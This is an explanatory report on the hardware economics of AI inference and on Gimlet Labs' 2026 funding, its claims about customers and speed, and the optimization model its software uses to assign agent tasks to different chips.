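# Gimlet Labs' $80 million Series A and its inference cloud of mixed chips

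## What is AI inference, and why do agents make it harder?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Training sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The parameters then stay fixed during inference, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a coding assistant a job. A developer pays for training once per model, but for inference with every use. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), total spending on inference has become comparable to the cost of training, and in some cases exceeds it.

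Gimlet Labs, a San Francisco company, runs inference on several kinds of chip at once and gives each part of the work to the chip that suits it. This only makes sense because a single request puts very different demands on a chip as it runs.

### One request from prompt to answer

Language models read and write tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. For example, a model might read a 2,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer. The model in this example has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 GB at one byte each, and it is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. It runs on an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA lists with 80 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read its memory) of 3.35 terabytes a second.

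The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. Each parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, so 2,000 tokens require about 280 trillion operations. An H100 can do at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second (half of NVIDIA's headline figure, which assumes a shortcut for models with many zeros in them), so prefill takes at least 0.14 seconds. Arithmetic is the bottleneck, since fetching the 70 GB of parameters takes only 0.02 seconds. The chip loads each parameter once and uses it for all 2,000 tokens.

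Prefill also leaves something behind. For every token the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which all later tokens refer back to, and the chip keeps them in a store called the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

Llama 3 70B, an open model of the size in the example, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, its keys and values take up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 0.66 GB for the example prompt. *SAGA* (2026) puts the figure at 10.7 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens.

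Then comes decode, the writing of the answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time, and for every single token the chip reads all 70 GB of parameters again, plus the KV cache. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The reading takes 0.021 seconds, some 300 times as long, and for nearly all of that time the arithmetic units have nothing to do. The best possible speed for one user is simply

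tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

which for the H100 is 3.35 TB ÷ 70 GB, or about 48. The 500-token answer takes more than ten seconds, after a prompt that took a fraction of one.

Newer chips raise the ceiling by reading faster. The table applies the same division to NVIDIA's specifications for two later GPUs, the B200 and the current-generation Rubin.

| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for one user, 70 GB model | Memory left after the weights |
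|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s | 10 GB |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 tokens/s | 110 GB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 274 tokens/s | 218 GB |

Reading fewer bytes per token would raise these ceilings, but adding arithmetic units would not. Patel and Singh calculate that an H100 can generate at most 24 tokens a second with the same model at two bytes per parameter, and at most 96 at half a byte. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the bytes read per token by using only some of their parameters for each one, though all of the parameters must still be held in memory. Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each read by having a small model guess several tokens for the large one to check together.

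Real systems fall short of the ceiling, sometimes by a lot. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decode on models of around 7 billion parameters and found that an H100 used 27% of its bandwidth, while the much slower L4 used 81%. The paper attributes the gap to the time the host processor needs to launch each kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Each read of a 70 GB model takes longer, so that overhead should matter less, but the figures in the table are still limits rather than forecasts.

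### Many users on one chip

Reading 70 GB to write one token for one person is wasteful. The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip processes many users' requests together and reads each parameter once for all of them. Suppose 20 people share the H100, each with 1,500 tokens of text. Their KV caches add up to almost 10 GB, which just about fills the memory left over by the parameters. Each step now reads 80 GB instead of 70, so each user gets about 42 tokens a second instead of 48, a slowdown hardly anyone would notice. The chip as a whole produces about 840 tokens a second, more than 17 times its output with one user.

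Erdil derives a useful limit on batch size, the point at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters. Adding users beyond that point slows everyone down and saves nothing. For the H100 and one-byte parameters, his formula gives roughly 295 users. In the example, memory fills up long before that, because 295 users would have room for only about 100 tokens of text each.

Operators can spread a model over several chips to pool their memory and bandwidth. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research arm, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled Llama 3 70B on eight chips, each with 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, leaving out software overhead. A single user with a context of 4,000 tokens gets 486 tokens a second. When the memory is full of users, the system delivers about 48,000 tokens a second in total and 43 to each user. Each user's rate falls because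 every step then has to read all 768 GB of memory, which takes about 24 milliseconds at the combined 32 TB/s.

So total output went up a hundredfold and each user's speed fell to an eleventh. The industry calls the first quantity throughput, the tokens per second delivered to all users, and the second interactivity, the tokens per second delivered to one. Tom's Hardware compares the choice to the old rule that a buyer may pick only two of "fast, big, or cheap". An operator can run the same chips for high throughput, high interactivity or anything in between, and charge accordingly. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), a series from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites the premium-priced "fast modes" on the market as evidence that customers will pay extra for speed.

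### Capacity against speed

All these GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, placed right beside the processor. The alternative is SRAM, which chipmakers build into the processor. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up far more silicon per byte, so a chip can hold very little of it. According to Patel and Singh, Groq's chip has hundreds of megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80 TB/s, 24 times that of an H100. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of SRAM and bandwidth in the petabytes per second.

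That speed requires many chips, because each one holds only a few hundred megabytes and Groq has to spread a 70 GB model over hundreds of them. One installation in Patel and Singh's survey needed 576 chips in about nine racks to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama at around 300 tokens a second per user. Davies and colleagues conclude from their model that DRAM designs produce more tokens per dollar and per watt, while SRAM designs can serve an individual user faster. Their employer mostly sells DRAM designs, but the physics behind the conclusion is hard to dispute. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, consider SRAM alone insufficient.

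Ma and Patterson, both at Google, think today's GPUs are poorly suited to decode and expect the mismatch to get worse. They report that from 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The 80-fold figure is only a rough guide because it is for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but not for language models. Patel and Singh find a smaller gap for 16-bit arithmetic, with the B200 having about seven times the arithmetic speed and four times the memory bandwidth of the A100, which is two generations older.

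HBM is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half from 2022 to 2025. Prices of every kind of memory then surged in 2026, which Ma and Patterson consider temporary. An operator who runs both phases on an HBM-based GPU pays for expensive bandwidth that prefill barely uses and for arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decode. Many operators therefore already run the two phases on separate servers, an arrangement called disaggregation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, uses ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill, according to Davies and colleagues.

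### What agents add

An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and often other models. A coding agent might open a file, run a test, look at the error and edit a line. At each step the model writes a short instruction, a tool carries it out, the program appends the result to the text so far, and the model runs again on the longer text.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median request used two tool calls, and the busiest tenth used 30 or more. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports averages on benchmark tasks, mostly between 12 and 62 rounds of model and tool calls per task. Nayak works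 at Gimlet Labs.

Much of this work doesn't need a GPU. In *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems*, Asgar, Nguyen and Katti (2025) describe an agent as a graph of tasks and rate what each task needs from the hardware. Prefill needs arithmetic, decode needs memory bandwidth, tool calls depend on the network, and parsing and formatting run on ordinary processors. The ratings are the authors' estimates, and Asgar and Nguyen are at Gimlet, but the independent studies don't contradict the ratings.

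The mix of tokens in each agent call is arguably more unusual than the number of calls. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model had 119,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. With Llama 3 70B's cache, 119,000 tokens take up 39 GB. Reading that along with the weights lowers the B200's ceiling from 114 tokens a second to about 73. The large cache also limits batching, since the 110 GB left on a B200 would hold more than 200 of the short chats from the earlier example but only two of these agents. In Davies and colleagues' model, the output of the eight chips falls from 48,000 tokens a second to 1,500 at a context of 128,000 tokens.

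Agents also pause the model's work while a tool runs, and the operator has to choose what happens to the agent's cache in the meantime. *Astraea* (2025) describes two extremes, keeping the cache in GPU memory, where it takes up space that other users need, or discarding it and repeating the prefill when the tool returns. Repeating 119,000 tokens of prefill on the 70-billion-parameter model would take an H100 over eight seconds at its full arithmetic speed, compared with 0.06 seconds for the 875 new tokens alone.

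To measure what happens when the memory runs out, Yuan and colleagues served a 27-billion-parameter model on two H100s and raised the number of simultaneous agents from 15 to 20. The share of input the system could take from the cache dropped from 99% to 17%, and each request's output slowed from 30 tokens a second to 17. When the caches fit in memory, decode took up 91% to 98.6% of the model's running time, even though agents' huge inputs suggest that prefill would take up most of it.

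How much a faster model would help depends on how much of the time goes to tools, and studies disagree on that share. Yuan and colleagues put it at 2% to 29% of the total. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that tools and their environments dominated or co-dominated the delay in five of ten applications. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, tools took about 60% of response time, but the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute made up 85% of all tool time. The median request spent 29 seconds on the model and 0.3 seconds on tools. The model therefore accounts for most of the wait in everyday requests, though it may be a minor part of the wait in long ones.

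Delays add up over an agent's task. Suppose a task needs 30 model calls, each writing 400 tokens and followed by two seconds of tool work, ignoring prefill. At 40 tokens a second, the 12,000 tokens take five minutes and the tools take one, for a total of six minutes. At 200 tokens a second, the writing takes one minute and the whole task takes two. In a chat, the same speedup would cut a 400-token reply from ten seconds to two, but 40 tokens a second is already faster than most people read. If each tool call takes ten seconds instead of two, the fivefold gain in token speed cuts the task from ten minutes to six, a saving of 40%. This is why *CacheWise* (2026) argues for judging inference systems for agents by the time to complete a whole session, rather than by the usual measures of delay per call.

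### Tokens per kilowatt

Data centres have to do all of this with a fixed supply of electricity. Ma and Patterson list power among the most common limits on a data centre's capacity, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. An operator who cannot get more power can sell more tokens only by producing more of them per kilowatt. The industry therefore often quotes tokens per second per kilowatt, or per megawatt for a whole site. An OpenAI infrastructure executive cited this measure alongside performance per dollar when SemiAnalysis launched its public inference benchmark, and NVIDIA advertises up to ten times more tokens per megawatt for its Rubin racks than for an earlier generation.

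The figure means little without the speed at which each user receives tokens. The H100 from the example draws up to 700 watts. It yields 1,200 tokens a second per kilowatt when serving 20 users at 42 tokens a second each, but fewer than 70 when serving one user at 48 tokens a second.

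## What did Gimlet Labs announce in March 2026?

On 23 March 2026, Gimlet Labs (2026) announced an $80 million Series A, the round of venture funding that usually follows a startup's seed money. Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley investment firm, led the round. Factory, which had led the seed round, invested again, and Eclipse, Prosperity7 and Triatomic joined. The round brought Gimlet's total funding to $92 million.

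In the same press release, Gimlet said it had signed up one of the top three frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) and one of the top three hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). It also said its technology runs models three to ten times faster for the same cost and power. These claims matter more than the funding, but nearly all of them come from Gimlet or its investors, and several are vaguer than they first appear.

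### What the money was for

Gimlet planned to hire more people and expand its inference cloud quickly, citing urgent demand from frontier labs. It runs this cloud in data centres it manages, though customers can also install the software in their own. Gimlet Labs' *Announcing Gimlet's Series A Raise*, a blog post from the same day, describes the practical difficulty in such data centres of connecting chips whose makers never meant them to work together and cooling chips that give off different amounts of heat.

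In an interview for Cerebral Valley's *Gimlet is Making AI Infrastructure 10X More Powerful*, Gimlet's chief executive, Zain Asgar, said he expected the service to run on tens of megawatts, if not hundreds, in the near term. An AI data centre costs tens of millions of dollars per megawatt, including chips, so $80 million would pay for a few megawatts at most. Gimlet would need other operators' hardware for the rest, and Asgar said it already obtained capacity this way.

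Gimlet did not disclose its valuation in the Series A. In September, it raised another $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion. According to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*, that was 16 times the last valuation from PitchBook, a database of private companies, which puts the earlier valuation at just under $190 million. If that was the company's value after the Series A, the new investors got more than 40% of the company for their $80 million. That would be a large share for one round, so PitchBook's figure may exclude the new money or date from an earlier round.

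### From the launch to the Series A

Gimlet had launched publicly five months earlier, on 22 October 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs launches with $12M to port AI agents across chips* (2025) reported that Factory led the $12 million seed round. Individual investors included Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, Dylan Field of the design software company Figma, and Raghu Raghuram, a former chief executive of VMware. Bloomberg Law's *Intel CEO-Backed Startup Seeks Role as an AI Chip Matchmaker* (2025) reported that Gimlet was presenting itself as the VMware of the AI era. VMware's software let companies run several workloads on one server and so get more use out of machines they already owned.

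At the launch, Gimlet Labs mainly emphasized its mission to make AI workloads ten times more efficient, partly by using capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The only chipmakers it named were NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. By March, the emphasis had moved to speed. The Series A post describes "Inference Speed Wars" in which model developers spend billions of dollars to make agents respond faster, and the press release prominently features SRAM-centric chips like those of Cerebras.

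The intended customers changed too. In October Gimlet invited developers to join a waiting list for a hosted platform. In March, SiliconANGLE's *Multichip inference cloud startup Gimlet Labs receives $80M* (2026) said that the software was for the largest AI labs and data centres rather than ordinary developers. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet was aiming at frontier labs, the most successful young AI companies, and "sovereign neoclouds", newer cloud companies that supply AI computing to a particular country. He said that all of them have to operate at a large scale because smaller companies wouldn't gain enough.

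### The founders

Gimlet's founders are Asgar, Michelle Nguyen, Omid Azizi, Natalie Serrino and James Bartlett. All five had worked together at Pixie Labs, which made observability software that shows engineers what their programs are doing while they run. Asgar co-founded Pixie, and the software company New Relic bought it in 2020. According to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo's Investment in Gimlet* (2026), Nguyen designed Pixie's core system for handling data, Azizi designed the part that collected it, and Serrino and Bartlett were founding engineers.

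Pixie gave the team practice in building software that other companies install deep inside their systems, as Gimlet now asks its customers to do, but it did not make chips or run AI models for customers. The team's knowledge of chips comes largely from Asgar, who worked on hardware design at NVIDIA while writing a doctorate on energy-efficient GPUs. He later worked at Google on the image search that became Google Lens, and he still teaches at Stanford as an adjunct professor. Eclipse, one of the Series A investors, dates Gimlet's founding to 2023 and describes the company as a spin-out from a Stanford research project.

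Gimlet was still a small company. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that it had about ten people at the start of 2025 and 29 at the end, and that he expected the number to nearly double within six months.

### Revenue and customer numbers

Gimlet claims eight-figure revenue, which could mean anything from $10 million to just under $100 million. Even the low end would be impressive for a company of 30 people. Gimlet had already made the claim at its October launch, and the March press release repeats it when describing that launch, saying that the company came out of stealth "with eight-figure revenues". Some coverage presented the figure as current. CRN's *AI Inference Software Startup Gimlet Labs Raises $80M In Series A Funding* reported that the company "now has" revenue of that size, and SiliconANGLE, citing an interview Asgar gave to TechCrunch, wrote that Gimlet was already generating eight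 figures. Gimlet did not specify whether it meant a year's sales, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve or the value of signed contracts.

Gimlet said in its press release and blog post that its customer base had tripled in the five months since the launch. According to SiliconANGLE's account of the TechCrunch interview, Asgar said it had doubled in four months. These figures could both be true if the customer base grew by half in the first month and then doubled over the next four. A slip in the interview would explain the difference equally well.

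Either way, the multiple is hard to interpret because Gimlet has not given a starting number. A company that sells only to very large buyers may have few customers, and going from three to nine would also triple the count. For such a company, the customers' identities and spending are more informative than their number.

### The unnamed lab and hyperscaler

Gimlet described its work with leading AI and cloud companies differently in different places. The press release mentions one of the top three frontier labs and one of the top three hyperscalers, the blog post mentions "a top frontier lab and a hyperscaler", and Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet was "working directly with a top frontier lab". Gimlet did not explain how it ranked either group. The top three hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Labs have no official ranking, though most people in the industry would put OpenAI,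 Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the top.

It also did not specify how much these customers were buying. A "customer" could be a frontier lab testing a few racks or one moving a large share of its traffic to Gimlet's cloud.

Gimlet still had not disclosed either name when it raised more money six months later. In its September press release, Gimlet Labs (2026) repeated the March claim in the same terms. On the same day, Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B* of working with "frontier labs", now in the plural, but named none. Around that time, Asgar told Bloomberg that Gimlet's customers included AI labs and financial firms but declined to identify any, according to a Chinese-language account of the interview, Z Potentials' *速递｜AI算力调度公司Gimlet Labs获3亿美元投资，估值已达30亿美元* (2026). Large buyers often insist on such secrecy, so the missing names are no reason to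 think the claim false, but without them outsiders cannot verify it.

### Why labs guard their weights

If a frontier lab does run its own models through Gimlet, that is unusual. Gimlet said in its Series A post that it was grateful for the chance to run proprietary frontier models because labs do not typically entrust them to inference providers.

The reason is that a trained model is a file of numbers, though a lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training it. Gimlet says it works with models of more than a trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied the file could run the model without paying for its training, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the lab could not get the copy back.

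To run a model, a provider must load the weights into its chips' memory, and the chips ordinarily need them unencrypted to do the arithmetic. Gimlet's software also has to know how a model is built in order to divide it. Asgar and colleagues describe how the software traces a model, breaks it into parts and assigns the parts to different accelerators. Labs often keep a model's structure secret, as well as its weights. For these reasons, most independent inference providers mainly serve models whose weights anyone can download.

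Labs do rely on other companies' data centres. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's machines, for example, and Anthropic's on Amazon's and Google's. But those three companies are among the largest in the world, have large security departments, and have invested heavily in the labs they host, whereas Gimlet had about 30 employees.

The lab may not have had to send its weights anywhere. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that the frontier labs and neoclouds are "definitely in the self-hosted camp", meaning that Gimlet's software runs on hardware someone else provides, while the young AI companies want to send requests to Gimlet's cloud. Channel Insider's *Gimlet Labs Secures $300M to Scale AI Infrastructure Capacity* says that customers who install the software themselves can keep their workloads on their own systems. That would remove much of the risk, though the lab would still have to trust Gimlet's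 code to handle the weights. But Gimlet's blog post says these models run "on our infrastructure", which sounds more like its own data centres. The phrase could also include its software, and Gimlet did not clarify which it meant. Gimlet also did not describe in the March announcements how it protects the weights in either arrangement, such as through encryption or limits on employee access.

### Six chip companies

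Gimlet also said it was "working with" NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Arm, Cerebras and d-Matrix. SiliconANGLE called most of these companies partners, but Gimlet's work with them had reached very different stages.

Gimlet had supported chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel since at least the October launch. Gimlet and d-Matrix had also tested a setup in which d-Matrix's Corsair accelerator shared the work with a GPU. Gimlet and Cerebras did not announce until September that Cerebras would supply Gimlet with systems drawing roughly 100 megawatts, as Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters in *Cerebras to supply AI systems to cloud computing startup Gimlet Labs*. A month later, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* that the agreement added Cerebras to the accelerators Gimlet's cloud supports and that private deployments were already running. Arm designs processors and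 licenses the designs to other companies. According to Z Potentials, Gimlet was still working with Arm in September to make its software compatible with Arm's chip technologies.

So Gimlet could already use some of the chips on the March list and was preparing to use the others. The Cerebras agreement is the best documented of the six relationships because both companies announced it and gave its size.

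### What "3 to 10 times faster" means

In the press release, Gimlet claimed "3-10X faster speed for the same cost and power envelope", including for the biggest frontier models. Asgar made a separate claim in the release that customers were seeing "an order of magnitude better performance per watt", or roughly a tenfold gain.

Speed presumably means interactivity, while performance per watt is normally the total output for all users divided by the power the system draws. As in the earlier H100 example, an operator can increase speed by serving fewer people at once, but this lowers performance per watt.

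A system that is ten times faster at the same power therefore produces ten times as many tokens per watt only if it still serves the same number of users. If it serves a tenth as many, its output per watt is unchanged. Gimlet did not give the number of users for either claim, nor did it specify the model, the prompt length or the all-GPU system it used for comparison.

Cost is another weak point. Gimlet promised the same cost in its press release but only the same power in its blog post. SRAM-centric systems need so many chips to hold a large model that one could stay within a data centre's power limit and still cost far more to buy.

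The wording shifted again in September, as the table shows.

| Date | Source | Claim | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gimlet Labs, press release | 3 to 10 times faster | Cost and power |
| March 2026 | Asgar, quoted in that release | About 10 times the performance per watt | Power |
| March 2026 | Gimlet Labs, blog post | 3 to 10 times faster on models of over a trillion parameters with long contexts | Power |
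| September 2026 | Gimlet Labs, press release | Up to 10 times the throughput and interactivity | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Asgar and colleagues, blog post | 5 to 10 times faster, or a similar gain in throughput | Power for the speed gain, latency for the throughput gain |

The last row is the clearest because it treats speed and throughput as alternatives, so an operator can have either faster answers or more answers at the old speed. A reader of the September press release could easily conclude that customers get both at once. Even the blog post is inconsistent, since one of its captions gives the older range of 3 to 10.

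The tenfold figure also began as an ambition. It was Gimlet's mission in October, and Asgar still called it a goal in the TechCrunch interview, as SiliconANGLE reported, but in the press release he presented it as a gain customers already had. In the interview he supported the figure by saying that existing hardware runs at only 15% to 30% efficiency. Using all the idle capacity would multiply output by 3.3 to 6.7, so a tenfold gain would also require chips that do the same work with less power. Some GPU capacity also stays idle during decode however well the operator schedules the work.

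Gimlet published no customer measurements with the announcement. The press release links to the company's d-Matrix test, but that test covers only one setup and doesn't show what results a frontier lab would get with its own models.

### Why Menlo invested

Menlo wrote that it had been looking for some time for a company that could provide the infrastructure to run AI agents, because a single task may involve dozens of model calls, searches and tool calls. The firm thinks no single chip can handle prefill, decode and tool calls efficiently.

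It also thinks the necessary hardware already exists. GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, SRAM-centric accelerators provide speed, ordinary processors coordinate the work, and operators are finding new uses for older GPUs instead of retiring them. Tim Tully, the Menlo partner behind the investment, argues that the industry lacked software to make these chips work together, and that Gimlet has built it. Developers can bring models written with standard tools such as PyTorch without rewriting them for each chip.

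The founders also appealed to Tully. He had known Asgar since working at the software company Splunk and had watched him build Pixie. He was impressed that the same group had chosen to work together again on a harder problem.

Menlo wrote that top frontier labs increasingly pair SRAM-centric accelerators with GPUs and rely on Gimlet to coordinate them, but Gimlet itself claimed only one such lab at the time. Menlo has a financial interest in Gimlet's success, so its post is better evidence of why it invested than of how widely labs use the software. Menlo also lists Anthropic and the database companies Neon and Pinecone among its AI investments.

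The technical part of the argument is fairly safe, since the different demands of prefill and decode are well established. It is less clear that labs and cloud companies with thousands of their own engineers will buy the software from a startup. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that customers first ask how long it would take to build the same thing themselves, so a 20% improvement would never be enough to win them over. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, welcomed the technology in comments to SiliconANGLE, but said that Gimlet still had to show it could run customers' workloads faster and more cheaply "without breaking anything".

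## How does the software decide which chip does which part of the work?

Gimlet's fullest public account of its software is *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems*, which Asgar and colleagues posted in July 2025, three months before the company's launch. The paper treats the choice of chips as an optimization problem. The software estimates each task's running time and cost on each type of chip, then looks for the cheapest combination that is fast enough. The paper presents a design with preliminary results, and Gimlet has since described only parts of that design as features of its cloud.

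### An agent as a graph

The paper's main example is a voice agent that answers spoken questions. One model turns the user's speech into text, and a language model reads it. If the language model needs more information, it searches the web, reads the results and perhaps searches again. Once it has enough, it writes an answer, and another model turns the answer into speech.

The paper represents this agent as a directed graph. Each task is a node, and an arrow between two tasks means that one needs the other's output. For example, the language model needs the transcript. A node can contain a smaller graph. The language model's node contains one node for prefill and one for decode, and the arrow between them represents the transfer of the KV cache.

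Steps with no arrow between them, such as two searches, can run at the same time. Prefill chips can also start on one user's prompt while decode chips are still generating another user's answer.

Loops are harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance how often the agent will search. The paper allows them if the system can, for instance, replace the loop with a limited number of copies of its tasks. Any such limit is a guess, since the number of tool calls varies widely between requests.

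The tasks also differ in what they need from hardware. When Asgar and colleagues applied their method to the voice agent, it put everything except the language model on ordinary processors, which are cheap and fast enough for the lighter tasks. The language model was then the main cost, so the interesting decisions are about where to run prefill and decode.

### Estimating time and cost

The paper estimates the time a task takes as

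tᵢⱼ = maxᵣ (θᵢⱼᵣ ÷ perfⱼᵣ) + lᵢ + dᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where i is the task, j is the type of hardware and r is a resource (compute, memory or bandwidth). The other symbols are:

- tᵢⱼ, the time that task i takes on hardware j
- θᵢⱼᵣ, how much of resource r the task uses there, such as the number of arithmetic operations or bytes read
- perfⱼᵣ, how much of that resource the hardware supplies per second
- lᵢ, a fixed delay, such as network latency or the time to launch a kernel
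- dᵢⱼ, the time to move data between devices
- δᵢⱼ, the time that chips sharing a task spend synchronizing their results.

The formula takes the maximum because a chip can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. In the earlier H100 example, arithmetic was slower for prefill and reading memory was slower for decode, so a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would halve the prefill time but leave the decode time unchanged. Operators can also use measured times instead of calculated ones.

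The cost of a task is

Costᵢⱼ = Σᵣ (θᵢⱼᵣ × cⱼᵣ) + γ × dᵢⱼ

where cⱼᵣ is the price of one unit of resource r on hardware j, and γ is the penalty for each unit of time spent moving data.

The formula charges a task only for what it uses, but an operator pays for the whole chip, including the arithmetic units that sit idle during decode. The unit prices therefore have to cover idle capacity, which depends on what else the chip is running. Batching causes a similar problem because the formula gives each task one fixed time and cost, while a chip's speed and cost per token change with the number of users it serves.

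### Choosing the cheapest plan

The software then chooses xᵢⱼ, the share of task i that goes to hardware j. It minimizes

Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ × Costᵢⱼ) + λ × Σᵢ sᵢ

under these conditions:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task, so that all of it runs somewhere.
- Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ × tᵢⱼ) − sᵢ ≤ T, where T is the latency target and sᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the time by which task i may overrun it.
- Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ × θᵢⱼᵣ) ≤ capⱼᵣ, where capⱼᵣ is the total amount of resource r available on hardware j.
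- Every xᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1.

The penalty λ sets how heavily the software weighs lateness against money. A very high λ makes the target a hard limit, while a low one lets the software miss the target when that saves enough money.

Asgar and colleagues call the problem convex. In a convex problem, any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted, and it costs no more than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. A solver that keeps improving its plan therefore can't get stuck on one that beats similar plans but isn't the best overall. Under the conditions above, the problem is even simpler because every expression in it is linear. Solvers routinely handle linear problems with many thousands of variables.

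The paper also includes an optional throughput condition, Σᵢ (1 ÷ tᵢ) ≥ R, where tᵢ is the time task i takes under the plan and R is the required rate. This condition isn't convex. If one plan runs two tasks in 10 and 30 milliseconds and another runs them in 30 and 10, the sum for each plan is 1/10 + 1/30, or about 0.133. An even blend of the plans takes 20 milliseconds for each task, so its sum is only 0.1. If R is 0.12, both plans meet the condition but their blend doesn't.

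Two other simplifications matter more in practice. The target T applies to each task separately, so three 100-millisecond tasks in a row would meet a 120-millisecond target even though the user waits 300 milliseconds. The transfer time dᵢⱼ depends only on where one task runs, but a KV cache has to move only if prefill and decode run on different chips. A planner can fix the first by adding up the times along each path through the graph. Fixing the second requires an extra variable for every pair of placements, which makes the problem larger but can keep it linear.

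### The paper's example, corrected

The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical figures. It takes one request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, sets a limit of 120 milliseconds, and uses two types of chip, one fast and expensive, the other slower and cheap. The example adds up the times, as a user would want.

| Prefill | Decode | Time | Cost | Within 120 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
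| Fast | Fast | 80 + 25 = 105 ms | $0.08 + $0.03 = $0.11 | Yes |
| Fast | Cheap | 80 + 10 + 30 = 120 ms | $0.08 + $0.005 + $0.01 = $0.095 | Yes, exactly |
| Cheap | Cheap | 130 + 30 = 160 ms | $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06 | No |

In the middle row, moving the KV cache adds 10 milliseconds and half a cent. The paper omits prefill on cheap chips with decode on fast ones, but that combination would also fail because prefill alone takes 130 milliseconds on cheap chips. The best plan is therefore prefill on fast chips and decode on cheap ones, which costs 14% less than using fast chips for everything.

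The paper contains two arithmetic errors. Its price list gives $0.0008 per token for prefill and $0.0006 for decode on the fast chips, but its calculation uses a tenth of each. At the listed prices, the first two plans would cost $1.10 and $0.815, so the mixed plan would still be 26% cheaper. The paper also gives the cost of the all-cheap plan as $0.07, but its figures add up to $0.06.

The second slip doesn't matter with a hard limit, but it would with a soft one. The all-cheap plan is 40 milliseconds late and costs $0.035 less than the mixed plan, so the software should choose it whenever λ is below about $0.0009 per millisecond. The misprinted cost would lower that threshold to about $0.0006.

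The decode time is even odder, because writing 500 tokens in 25 milliseconds would mean 20,000 tokens a second for a single user, hundreds of times the H100's ceiling in the earlier example. The 25 milliseconds make more sense as the time for one token. In that case, the limit covers only the wait until the answer starts, and the full answer takes about 12.6 seconds on fast chips and 15.1 on the mixed plan. The customer would then save 14% and wait 20% longer, which may be a good deal for a chatbot but not necessarily for a coding agent that makes 30 calls in a row.

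### When a task cannot be split

All of this assumes that xᵢⱼ can be a fraction. According to the paper, it has to be 0 or 1 in most systems, because each task runs on only one type of chip. The problem is then no longer convex, because a plan halfway between two permitted plans can assign half a task to each type of chip, which isn't allowed. It becomes an integer program, which can take impractically long to solve as it grows.

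If the limit in the example is tightened to 119 milliseconds and each request has to follow one plan, only the all-fast plan qualifies, at $0.11. With fractions, the solver can send 14 of every 15 requests through the mixed plan and one through the all-fast plan, for an average of exactly 119 milliseconds and $0.096. But the 14 requests on the mixed plan each take 120 milliseconds and miss the limit. Dividing traffic by fractions makes sense if the operator cares about average latency, but most operators promise a maximum, or a time that nearly all requests will meet.

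For a single simple agent, the restriction to whole numbers causes no difficulty. Five tasks and six types of chip allow 7,776 assignments, and a computer can check every one. Thirty tasks allow more than 10²³, which is too many to check. For problems that large, solvers usually start with the fractional version, which gives a lower limit on the cost of the whole-number plan, and search from there.

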